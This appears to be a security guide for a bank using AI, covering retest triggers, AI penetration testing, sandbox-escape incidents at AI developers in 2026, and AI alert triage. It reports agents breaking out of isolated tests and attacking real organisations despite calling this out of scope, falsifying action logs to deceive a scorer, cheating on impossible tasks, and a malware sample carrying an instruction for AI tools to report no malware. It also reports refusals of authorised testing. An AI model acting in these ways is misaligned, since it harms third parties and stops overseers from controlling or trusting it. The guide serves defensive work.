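A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested, including its prompt, tools and data. The bank needs a list of changes that trigger a retest, because developers under pressure will otherwise decide that each change is too small to retest.

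| Trigger | Why it matters | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| New base model or retraining | Any earlier result may no longer hold; new data may contain poison | All tests |
| New system prompt | Can change how the model treats instructions in documents | Fixed attacks, then new adaptive ones |
| New tool or wider permission | A manipulated model can do more harm | The script of forbidden actions; injections aimed at the tool |
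| New file type or document-reading software | Hidden text may reach the model by a new route | Injections in every accepted format |
| Revised lending policy or search index | The new text enters the model's input | Fixed attacks; honest applications |
| New or altered filter | Attackers will look for ways around it | Adaptive attacks on the filter; honest applications |
| New server software or compressed weights | The same model may behave differently | Fixed attacks; comparison with earlier scores |
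| A newly published attack, or a real one that worked | Other attackers will copy it | That attack and variations on it |
| Six months without any of these | Attackers have better models than before | Adaptive attacks |

Fixed attacks are weak evidence of security, but they are useful for testing changes. If an injection that failed last month now works, the latest change has probably weakened the assistant, and the bank can find this out in an hour. The bank should save every injection that has ever succeeded and run them all automatically before each release. If they all fail, this shows only that old weaknesses have not returned, so larger changes still require people or programs to look for new ones.

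A more capable model may not be safer than the one it replaces. Princeton University researchers studied 14 models and found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had improved only slightly. In Gray Swan's competition, the most vulnerable model was also one of the more capable. Before retiring the old model, the bank should test the new one with the same attacks on the same applications.

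Companies that rent a model over the internet also face the risk that the provider can change how it runs the model without telling them. NAAIMES lists compressed weights, faulty settings and altered limits on text length among the causes of such changes, and notes that the changes are hard to see in average scores. A customer can run a few dozen fixed attacks and ordinary tasks every night and investigate if the results shift. The bank runs its model on its own servers, so it can detect changes by comparing the hashes in its log with those of the version it tested.

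Each time developers see which held-back applications the assistant failed on and adjust it, those applications become part of the tuning set, and a later pass on them is weaker evidence. The bank should replace them after every major round of testing. It should also keep the last version that passed, including its weights, prompt, filters and settings, so that it can return to that version when a new one fails.

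## Using AI for authorised attacks and attack-capability tests

The servers, web portal and staff accounts around the loan assistant need a penetration test, in which the owner authorises an attack on the real systems, within agreed limits, to find weaknesses. An AI agent can now do much of this work. It scans the network, picks a target, probes it, tries to break in, and starts again with whatever access it has gained.

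An attack-capability test needs the same skills as an authorised attack, but its purpose is to find out how much damage the model could do. A developer or a government institute gives the model artificial break-in exercises. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text (the "flag") from another machine. Developers usually switch off the model's safeguards to see what it can do without them, and they run the exercises thousands of times. In 2026, several agents got out of such exercises and attacked organisations that had never agreed to a test.

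### Rules of engagement

Both kinds of test need written rules before they start, though the rules differ in detail:

| Rule | Penetration test of the bank | Attack-capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Written authority | The bank signs, and so does any supplier whose systems the agent may touch | The developer and any partner that runs the exercise sign |
| Permitted targets | A list of addresses, accounts and techniques | The exercise's own machines and nothing else |
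| Network isolation | A gateway passes traffic only to listed addresses | No internet; one connection to the model |
| Live supervision | One person watches the agent, another the bank's network | A program watches every run, and a person answers its alarms |
| Stop procedure | Either watcher can stop the agent without asking | An alarm ends the run automatically |
| Logs | Every command and connection, in a log the agent cannot reach | The same, plus the model's written reasoning |
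| Third parties | Contacts at each supplier; who calls them, and how soon | A plan for warning strangers whom the agent may have reached |

The bank can authorise attacks only on systems it owns, so the agent must stop at the bank's side of the connection to the credit bureau unless the bureau also signs the authorisation. The AI Act's exclusions for some security tools don't change this, because they don't permit anyone to enter another company's computers.

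In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) applied rules of this kind on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. They ruled any contact with unlisted systems out of scope, including the university's other systems and its cloud providers. They also banned anything that could interrupt a service, destroy data, lock people out of their accounts or trick staff. A researcher watched each agent throughout, and someone from the IT department watched the network.

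The researchers could stop an agent by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. Having all three options is useful because ending the process may not stop other programs that the agent has started. No agent went out of scope.

### What an AI penetration tester finds and costs

Ten professionals and several agents searched this network. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that divides up the work, helper agents that each investigate one target, and a checking step that tries to reproduce every finding before submitting it. The researchers scored findings for technical difficulty and severity, and compared the first ten hours of work. A version of ARTEMIS that combined models from three companies came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

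The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the paper's figure of $60 for a professional. The $18 an hour in the paper's abstract is for a version that used only GPT-5 and beat five of the ten professionals.

| Tester | Cost of ten hours | Findings submitted | Valid | Cost per valid finding | Cost including checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, several models | $590 | 11 | 9 | $66 | $139 |
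| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | $182 | 11 | 6 | $30 | $140 |
| Average professional | $600 | 7.1 | 6.9 | $87 | $149 |

The last column assumes that someone earning $60 an hour spends an hour checking each finding. Most of the agents' price advantage then disappears, because the bank also pays for checking the false findings. The rest disappears if one person also watches a single agent for ten hours at the same wage, which brings the cost of the better version of ARTEMIS to about $206 per valid finding. A consultancy would charge more for a professional than the professional earns, so the real comparison is better for the agents than this one. Agents would clearly be cheaper if one person could safely watch several at once.

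Some of the false findings were not obvious. In one case, a server returned a code that normally means success, so ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, when the server had actually sent it back to the login page. ARTEMIS also missed a serious weakness that eight of the professionals found, because exploiting it required using a graphical interface. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on when their browsers would not open its page. The researchers later gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it found each of them at least once, which suggests that it had more trouble noticing weaknesses than exploiting them.

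The study has two limits that matter to a bank. It covered ten hours of testing, while penetration tests usually last one or two weeks. The IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so the results don't show whether an agent could have avoided detection.

A developer who tests a model only on short exercises, or only with simple software around it, could badly underestimate what it can do on a large network. In the same study by Lin and colleagues, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, when run inside ARTEMIS and 45.9% inside a simpler program called CyAgent. On the live network, it scored 53.2 points inside ARTEMIS and 19.4 inside CyAgent.

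These were 2025 models, and the incidents of 2026 are a better guide to current ones. OpenAI reports that its agents found previously unknown software flaws, ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, whereas ARTEMIS never had more than eight helpers working at once. But an incident does not provide a success rate, because nobody chose the targets in advance or counted the failures.

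### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal store of software packages that did. Some agents exploited flaws in the store to reach the internet. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and used them to get into Hugging Face's systems.

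OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the package store | An internal team observed disallowed internet access around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
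| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic made the store unavailable | Responders found that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by unknown AI agents | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the store | OpenAI investigated and stopped the ExploitGym runs |
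| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI informed Hugging Face |

OpenAI therefore informed Hugging Face 23 days after the June alert and nine days after the agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems. By then, Hugging Face had found the intrusion on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that sorts security alerts with the detection. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours rather than the usual days.

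Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the agents' activity and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in the package store. Two of the investigators work for METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and the third works for the safety organisation Redwood Research.

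Mistakes in the set-up gave many of these agents impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined in anyway.

In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, the agent had falsified small parts of the record of its actions, apparently to deceive the scorer. This is a practical reason to keep logs where the agent cannot alter them. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI in total and did not examine the company's response; OpenAI's report is the main source for that.

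### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. The review, which covered 141,006 runs, began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that all three happened in capture-the-flag exercises run with an outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that they could reach the internet without having to break out of anything.

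Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in August, when it was collecting transcripts for METR and found a batch that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as these.

| Model | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task | Anthropic found the January incident in August |
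| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | It continued after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it | PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |

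Anthropic notified its partner and the first three organisations on 27 July, although the earliest of those incidents dated from April. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. By September, it had notified everyone affected by all four incidents.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. The models had received false information about their surroundings and may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from it. Anthropic revised this view in September after further experiments. Researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the new evidence made a simulation much less plausible, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model, which had stopped by itself in the real incident,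 continued in most reruns. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

The revision matters to test designers because false information was not the only problem, so a more accurate prompt might not have been enough.

### Other cases

The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Here the internet access was deliberate, so a check for accidental connections would not have helped. The test needed a limit on which addresses the model could contact.

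Meta and Google have had similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real systems.

### How to keep the next test inside its limits

#### Check the isolation from outside

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic's partner intended its test machines to have open internet access. A simple check is to run a script on the test machine that tries to contact an internet server the tester controls, then look in that server's log. At Anthropic's partner, this would probably have revealed the open connection in minutes.

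A check that only tries a direct way out might have missed the problem at OpenAI, where a direct attempt would have failed but there was a route out through the package store. Testers therefore have to list every service that the test machines can reach and ask what an agent could do if it controlled that service. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model try to escape before the real test begins. They should do this under close supervision and without internet access, ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

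#### Do not rely on the prompt

A false statement such as "you have no internet access" may be worse than no statement, because it gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now recommends the instruction "You should not access the internet" instead. Prompts should also list what is in scope, which none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did.

Better prompts help prevent attacks on systems outside the exercise. In preliminary experiments at OpenAI, agents made such attacks less than 1% as often when they ran with the system prompt and software customers get. Opus 4.7 also attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But Mythos 5 responded less to such changes, and even rare failures will occur in a programme of 100,000 runs.

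#### Check targets outside the model

A gateway should refuse every connection to an address that isn't on the permitted list, whatever the model has concluded about the target. This would have blocked Opus 4.7's attack on the company that shared the fictional target's name. Exercise designers can also avoid that mistake by using names that end in ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet.

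In the bank's penetration test, the gateway would let the agent reach the portal and the servers on the list, but not the credit bureau. It should also limit requests per minute, since even an ordinary network scan can overload a permitted server.

#### Read the logs while the test is running

For most tests, Anthropic had automatically reviewed only a sample of the transcripts, after the runs had ended. Six of the 141,006 runs in its first review contained a break-in. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. The runs in the four incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had time to stop them.

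The monitor should check actions and network connections as well as the model's reasoning. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read the reasoning after a run, but these missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that it was in a simulation persuaded them too.

An alarm is also useless if the person who receives it has no clear duty to stop the test. OpenAI's June alert reached the company's responders, who correctly identified its source. The rules should therefore require responders to stop the test unless they have a reason to continue.

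#### Give the agent a way to succeed or stop

Impossible tasks contributed to several of the incidents. Many of OpenAI's agents started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks had no solution, and two of the Anthropic incidents began when the model could not reach its intended target. Testers can check that each exercise is solvable by running a known solution before giving the exercise to a model. The agent also needs a command that ends the run, because the early version of Opus 4.6 attacked third parties after it was unable to abort.

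### What the companies changed

OpenAI removed the package store from the research environment and now requires risky code to run in virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. It stopped all work on the research model and models derived from it. New monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

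Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests, moved the riskiest internal ones to stronger isolation, and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It now requires every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices, including live monitoring and checking the isolation before each test. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents.

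These claims come from the companies, which ran the monitors on incidents they already knew about. A monitor can do well on a familiar attack and miss a new one, as fixed prompt-injection tests have shown. METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents independently.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, which took place mostly over a weekend, the company fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, replaced the affected credentials, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

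### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable. According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), California also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

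The claims rest on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms or endangers the community. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and compensation for those who lost money. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it has published since July.

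OpenAI's own report supports part of the state's case. The company missed or failed to act on several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also points out. It is harder to establish whether the company "knew" that the models were too dangerous for that environment. The June responders knew that agents were using the package store to communicate and to move through the network, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of this. Other companies' alert logs can also become evidence of what they knew and when.

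### Who should have access to attack-capable models

If a bank uses an agent for its penetration test, the model may refuse the task. In the university study, two existing agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused although the university had authorised the test. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and met no refusals, so such refusals can block legitimate testing without reliably preventing misuse.

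Under tiered access, the provider keeps restrictions on the public version and lifts some of them for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that block malware development and the writing of attack code. Cybersecurity evaluators and some early partners work with reduced safeguards, and partners with access to Mythos 5 use it without cyber safeguards. OpenAI gives maintainers of open-source software conditional access to its security scanner, according to the newsletter CyberMaterial.

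The argument for tiers is that attack skills are easy to copy once they are in a model, so ten thousand people with an unrestricted model could attempt attacks that only a few specialists could manage before. An identity check makes misuse easier to trace and lets the provider close an account, while classifiers make the ordinary version less useful to criminals. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth.

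Hugging Face's experience is the main evidence on the other side. To investigate the break-in, its staff had to give a model large amounts of real attack code. The leading commercial models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own servers. On his weblog, programmer Simon Willison calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software. Hugging Face draws a narrower conclusion. It advises defenders to vet a capable model of their own and have it ready before an incident, but it does not oppose safeguards on commercial models.

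Lin and colleagues went further and published ARTEMIS for anyone to use. They argue that publication adds little risk because such tools are easy to build. They also argue that human testers are too expensive for continuous use and that many defenders can't get the commercial alternatives. The claim that these tools are easy to build applies better to the software around a model than to the model itself, which few organisations can afford to train.

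Tiered access looks justified for the strongest models, as long as approval is quick and small organisations can get it. Providers could also treat reading attack code differently from writing it, which would have helped Hugging Face without helping attackers much. The benefit of tiers lasts only until open-weight models catch up, but even a few months give defenders time to repair flaws.

However, identity checks would not have prevented the incidents of 2026. The agents were working for developers, their evaluation partner and a government institute, and any access scheme would have approved all of them. An approved tester still needs a sealed network, a list of targets and someone watching the test. The bank should apply for access well before its penetration test, and keep an open-weight model ready on an isolated server in case a commercial model refuses to help during a real attack.

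## Using AI for defence

A penetration test lasts a week or two, but the bank's security team has to look for intruders every day. AI can help the team sort alerts, find and fix vulnerabilities, and respond to an attack in progress. The AI needs different limits for each task, because wrongly dismissing an alert lets an intruder continue undetected, and a wrong response can stop the bank from working.

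| Task | The AI may read | The AI may change | Who approves | How the bank checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts | One alert and the log entries around it | The alert's status | Nobody approves single dismissals; an analyst reads everything else | Planted attacks; a sample of dismissed alerts |
| Finding and fixing vulnerabilities | Source code and a test copy of the system | A proposed patch, kept apart from the live code | A developer who knows the code | Repeat the attack, run the tests, read the patch |
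| Responding | Alerts that triage passed on; the list of systems | Listed actions that are easy to undo | An analyst, afterwards for small actions and beforehand for large ones | Review of every action; drills |

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the bank's computers record a million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

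- Real alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9 ≈ 1%

Harmless events outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to 1, so although the detector is rarely wrong about any single event, only about one in 100 of its alerts is real.

At 10 minutes each, 1,010 alerts would take 168 hours to read, which would fill an eight-hour day for 21 analysts. A team of four could read 192 alerts in a day. If they chose those alerts at random, they would miss about four in five of the real ones.

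### What second-stage triage has to achieve

In second-stage triage, an AI investigates each alert and either dismisses it or passes it to an analyst. If only 1% of alerts are real, the AI must dismiss 99% of the false ones and keep nearly all the real ones for half the alerts that reach an analyst to be real. Accuracy is a poor measure here because an AI that dismissed every alert would be right 99% of the time.

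*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on a sample of 1,247 alerts from four days of replayed network activity that included a staged attack. (An SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's alerts.) The attack accounted for 225 of the alerts. The model had to decide for itself what to look up in the logs. With each of five common ways of organising its work, it missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

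The records of these investigations suggest why. When the model's searches found nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Asking the model to review its own decisions made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones.

The researchers' own design, AIDA, requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert. One model gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first model's reasoning, and a third decides. The third can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the search was thorough enough. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 1.2% of the harmless ones.

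The table applies these rates to the bank's alerts, assuming an analyst costs $60 an hour. In the "best simple design", the most accurate of the five, the model makes a few searches and decides in one pass.

| | Analysts read everything | Best simple design | AIDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts reaching an analyst per day | 1,010 | 7 | 21 |
| Share of those that are real | 1% | 86% | 45% |
| Real alerts dismissed per day | Assumed none | 4.0 | 0.3 |
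| Daily cost of analysts and AI | $10,100 | $90 | $320 |
| Savings per dismissed real alert | – | $2,500 | $32,000 |

The last row is the break-even point. If a dismissed real alert costs the bank more than $32,000 on average, AIDA loses more than it saves compared with 21 analysts who never make a mistake. But the bank has only four analysts, who can read a fifth of the alerts, and AIDA would miss far fewer attacks than they would. It would still dismiss about 112 real alerts a year, three times as many as the detector misses. An intruder usually sets off several alerts, so the bank can still catch an attack after one dismissal unless the AI makes the same mistake each time.

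AIDA might miss the most dangerous attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts in the test, 220 came from two kinds of noisy website scan. AIDA missed four of the other five, including one of the two in which the attacker gained higher privileges. Five alerts are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but these are the ones a bank would most want to catch. Attacks also made up a much larger share of alerts in the test than the bank's 1%. In a second scenario, where 6% of the alerts were attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20.

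The bank therefore has to measure the miss rate on its own network by planting attacks. As with injection tests, 300 varied attempts without a miss would show a rate below 1%. Rereading a random 5% of dismissed alerts would take up an analyst's whole day, every day, and uncover a dismissed attack only about once in two months.

The bank could at least keep its logs in-house by running a small open-weight model itself. On a subset of 300 alerts, one such model, Qwen3.5 9B, did as well with AIDA as GPT-4.1 did. But Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, caught only 9% of the attacks.

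Models do much better when someone has already found the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave models the relevant network recording with each alert, and GPT-5 was nearly perfect at recognising false alarms. A vendor's demonstration that starts with a well-chosen file therefore shows little about how the product will perform on a live network.

Field evidence covers a more modest use of AI. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a study of 45 analysts at one organisation who sent GPT-4 3,090 queries over ten months. The most common use, at 31%, was to understand a computer command, followed by writing and editing text at 22%. Only some of the analysts kept using it. The survey also finds little rigorous evidence on whether such tools save more than they cost. In interviews with 25 practitioners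 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), the main concern was that staff would rely on the AI too much.

### Why a defensive agent is a target

Attackers write much of what a security team reads. A web server logs the name of each visitor's browser, which the visitor can change to any text. A login server may record whatever someone typed as a username. Attackers also write entire phishing emails and malware programs, and can add a line such as "authorised test, close this alert". In June 2025, the security company Check Point described a malware sample containing an instruction for AI tools to report that they had found no malware. The instruction failed against the models Check Point tried, but including it did the attacker no harm.

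A defensive agent's permissions also make it worth attacking. It may be able to read every system's logs, lock accounts and disconnect servers. An attacker who controls it can hide an intrusion, collect passwords that were logged by mistake, or shut the bank down.

The design patterns that protect the loan assistant from payslips also work here. An isolated model reads the log text and returns only a verdict, a reason from a fixed list, and the numbers of the entries it relied on. Code then checks that those entries exist. The model can search the logs for a few hours around the alert, but it cannot open the encrypted store of applicants' documents or edit the detection rules. If it could edit the rules, an attacker could then use a single successful injection to switch one off permanently.

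Some alerts should always go to a person, regardless of the model's output. At the bank, these would include a new administrator account, a missing log anchor and any refused write attempt by the loan assistant. Log text addressed to an AI should also go to a person, since there is no legitimate reason for it to appear in a browser identifier or username.

### Finding and fixing vulnerabilities

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, is the largest public test of AI on this task. In the final in August 2025, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of these flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found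 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote 11 patches for such flaws.

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the competition's code and records. Some of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but their findings are less flattering than the totals. Fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program many altered inputs until it crashes, could find 34 of the 63 flaws on its own in laboratory conditions. The finalists found 22 that fuzzing could not, for example because the input had to be a valid PDF or spreadsheet. The winner scored almost 80% more than the runner-up, mostly because its system kept running after close rivals' systems had stopped.

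Patches were less reliable than discoveries. Zhang and colleagues had two simple agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write patches for the planted flaws. They kept only the patches that passed every automatic check, which meant that the program still built, the crash was gone and the tests passed. Two people then read these patches and found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, such as by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. Among the finalists for which the study gives accuracy figures, the share of correct patches ranged from 23% to 100%.

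Reviewing the patches cost far more than generating them. The two agents used $341 of model time to produce 110 patches that passed the automatic checks, or about $3 per patch. Reading them took two person-weeks, or about 44 minutes per patch, which costs about $44 at $60 an hour. People will still have to read the patches that newer models write, though those patches will probably be better.

Results from 2026 show that such systems also work outside competitions. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA offered the finalists further prize money to examine important open-source software, and that by March they had found 83 vulnerabilities. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. So at most about one finding in 20 became a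 report. The companies reported these results themselves, and the number of reports does not show how many flaws the tool missed.

The bank can let an AI search the source code of the web portal and the tool gateway and attack a test copy of each. Every finding should come with an input that triggers the flaw, so that a program can confirm it before a person reviews it. The AI then proposes a patch but has no permission to release it. The bank repeats the attack, runs the tests and fuzzes the patched program. A developer who knows the code then checks whether each patch that passes removes the cause of the flaw.

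### Too many reports for the people who fix them

Most software contains open-source components, and many of these depend on a few volunteers. Someone who finds a flaw normally reports it privately, and the maintainers release a fix before anyone publishes the details. Reports produced with AI, at first false and later valid, have made this arrangement harder to sustain.

curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, has experienced both. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, recounts how the project, which he leads, received polite, confident reports about functions that did not exist, with invented crash records as evidence. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports. Reports later returned in large numbers, and this time most were of good quality. Many describe real bugs that are not security problems, or repeat what someone else found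 with the same tool. Each takes hours or days to assess, and few include a fix.

If a project receives one such report a day and each takes six hours to assess, the work takes 42 hours a week, more than a full-time job. Maintainers can reject false reports quickly once they recognise the pattern, but they have to read a plausible report carefully even if it turns out to be harmless. A Linux Foundation survey found that poor AI submissions affect large projects most and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

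Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready also protects users less than it used to. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. A small change to a public code repository might be enough. Madhavapeddy proposes patching and releasing faster, which is difficult for a project that already has a queue of reports.

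The curl project now runs AI code analysers and reviewers itself, which lets it find some flaws before outsiders do. The GitHub and Microsoft pilot checked findings before maintainers saw them. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation after widespread website outages in October, Quintin (2026) argues for paying for maintenance. Checking findings before reporting them looks like the fairest of these measures, because whoever runs the tool then has to deal with its mistakes. But it doesn't help with the growing number of valid reports, which require more people or more money.

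If the bank's AI finds a flaw in an open-source component, the bank should reproduce it, check whether it is a security problem, and send a tested patch with the report. The bank also has to install other people's fixes quickly. Its software bill of materials shows which systems contain the affected component, so the team can start updating them within minutes of a fix being released.

### The Defend part of NIST's profile

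NIST's Cyber AI Profile covers the use of AI for defence in a part called Defend. The profile was still awaiting its next draft in August 2026, when NIST released Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026), *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*. Defend goes through the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, suggests where AI could help, and adds cautions. These are some of the suggestions by Megas and colleagues:

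| Function | Where AI could help | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Scan logs for unusual events | Require human approval or a policy check before an AI changes the network or uses its privileges |
| Detect | Connect suspicious behaviour across many sources | Watch the defensive agents for unexpected file changes and calls to other services |
| Respond | Sort incident reports and recommend how to contain an attack | Be ready to remove a compromised agent's privileges quickly; decide in advance when to roll back an AI component |
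| Recover | Work out which systems to restore first | Confirm that a restored model has its expected accuracy and false-alarm rate |

Defend also gives each outcome a priority from 1 (highest) to 3. Monitoring networks and sorting incident reports get a 1, while containing an attack and removing the attacker get a 3, so the draft puts more weight on AI that helps people see an attack than on AI that acts against one. The draft sets no acceptable error rates, and its phrase "human approval or policy-based checks" leaves the bank to decide which actions need a person's approval.

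### When to let the AI act by itself

The main argument for automatic response is speed. An analyst who takes half an hour to read an alert at night may be too late. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, finds that AI is accelerating attacks and that agents have begun to carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a limited time to adopt advanced AI before strong attack tools become widely available. OpenAI sells such AI, and its argument does not measure how well automatic response works.

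The same evidence also supports ordinary security measures. The NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. GAO describes a February 2026 case in which an unskilled attacker used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. The bank should fix such weaknesses before it buys an automatic responder.

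Security software can cause great damage by accident because it runs on so many computers with high privileges. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker or AI decision involved.

The bank can compare the two risks with a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *L* the extra loss if the bank waits for an analyst, and *W* the cost of acting on a false alert. Acting at once is worthwhile if

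*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, which means *p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *L*).

With invented costs, and a wait of half an hour, the rule gives these results:

| Action | Cost if the alert is false (*W*) | Extra loss from waiting (*L*) | Act at once if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock one officer's account | €500 | €20,000 | 2.4% |
| Pause the loan assistant's writing | €2,000 | €50,000 | 3.8% |
| Disconnect the case system | €300,000 | €200,000 | 60% |

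A raw alert has a 1% chance of being real, which is too low to justify any of these actions. An alert that has passed AIDA's triage has a 45% chance, which is high enough to justify locking the account or pausing the assistant but not disconnecting the case system. The quality of the triage therefore determines how much the bank can automate.

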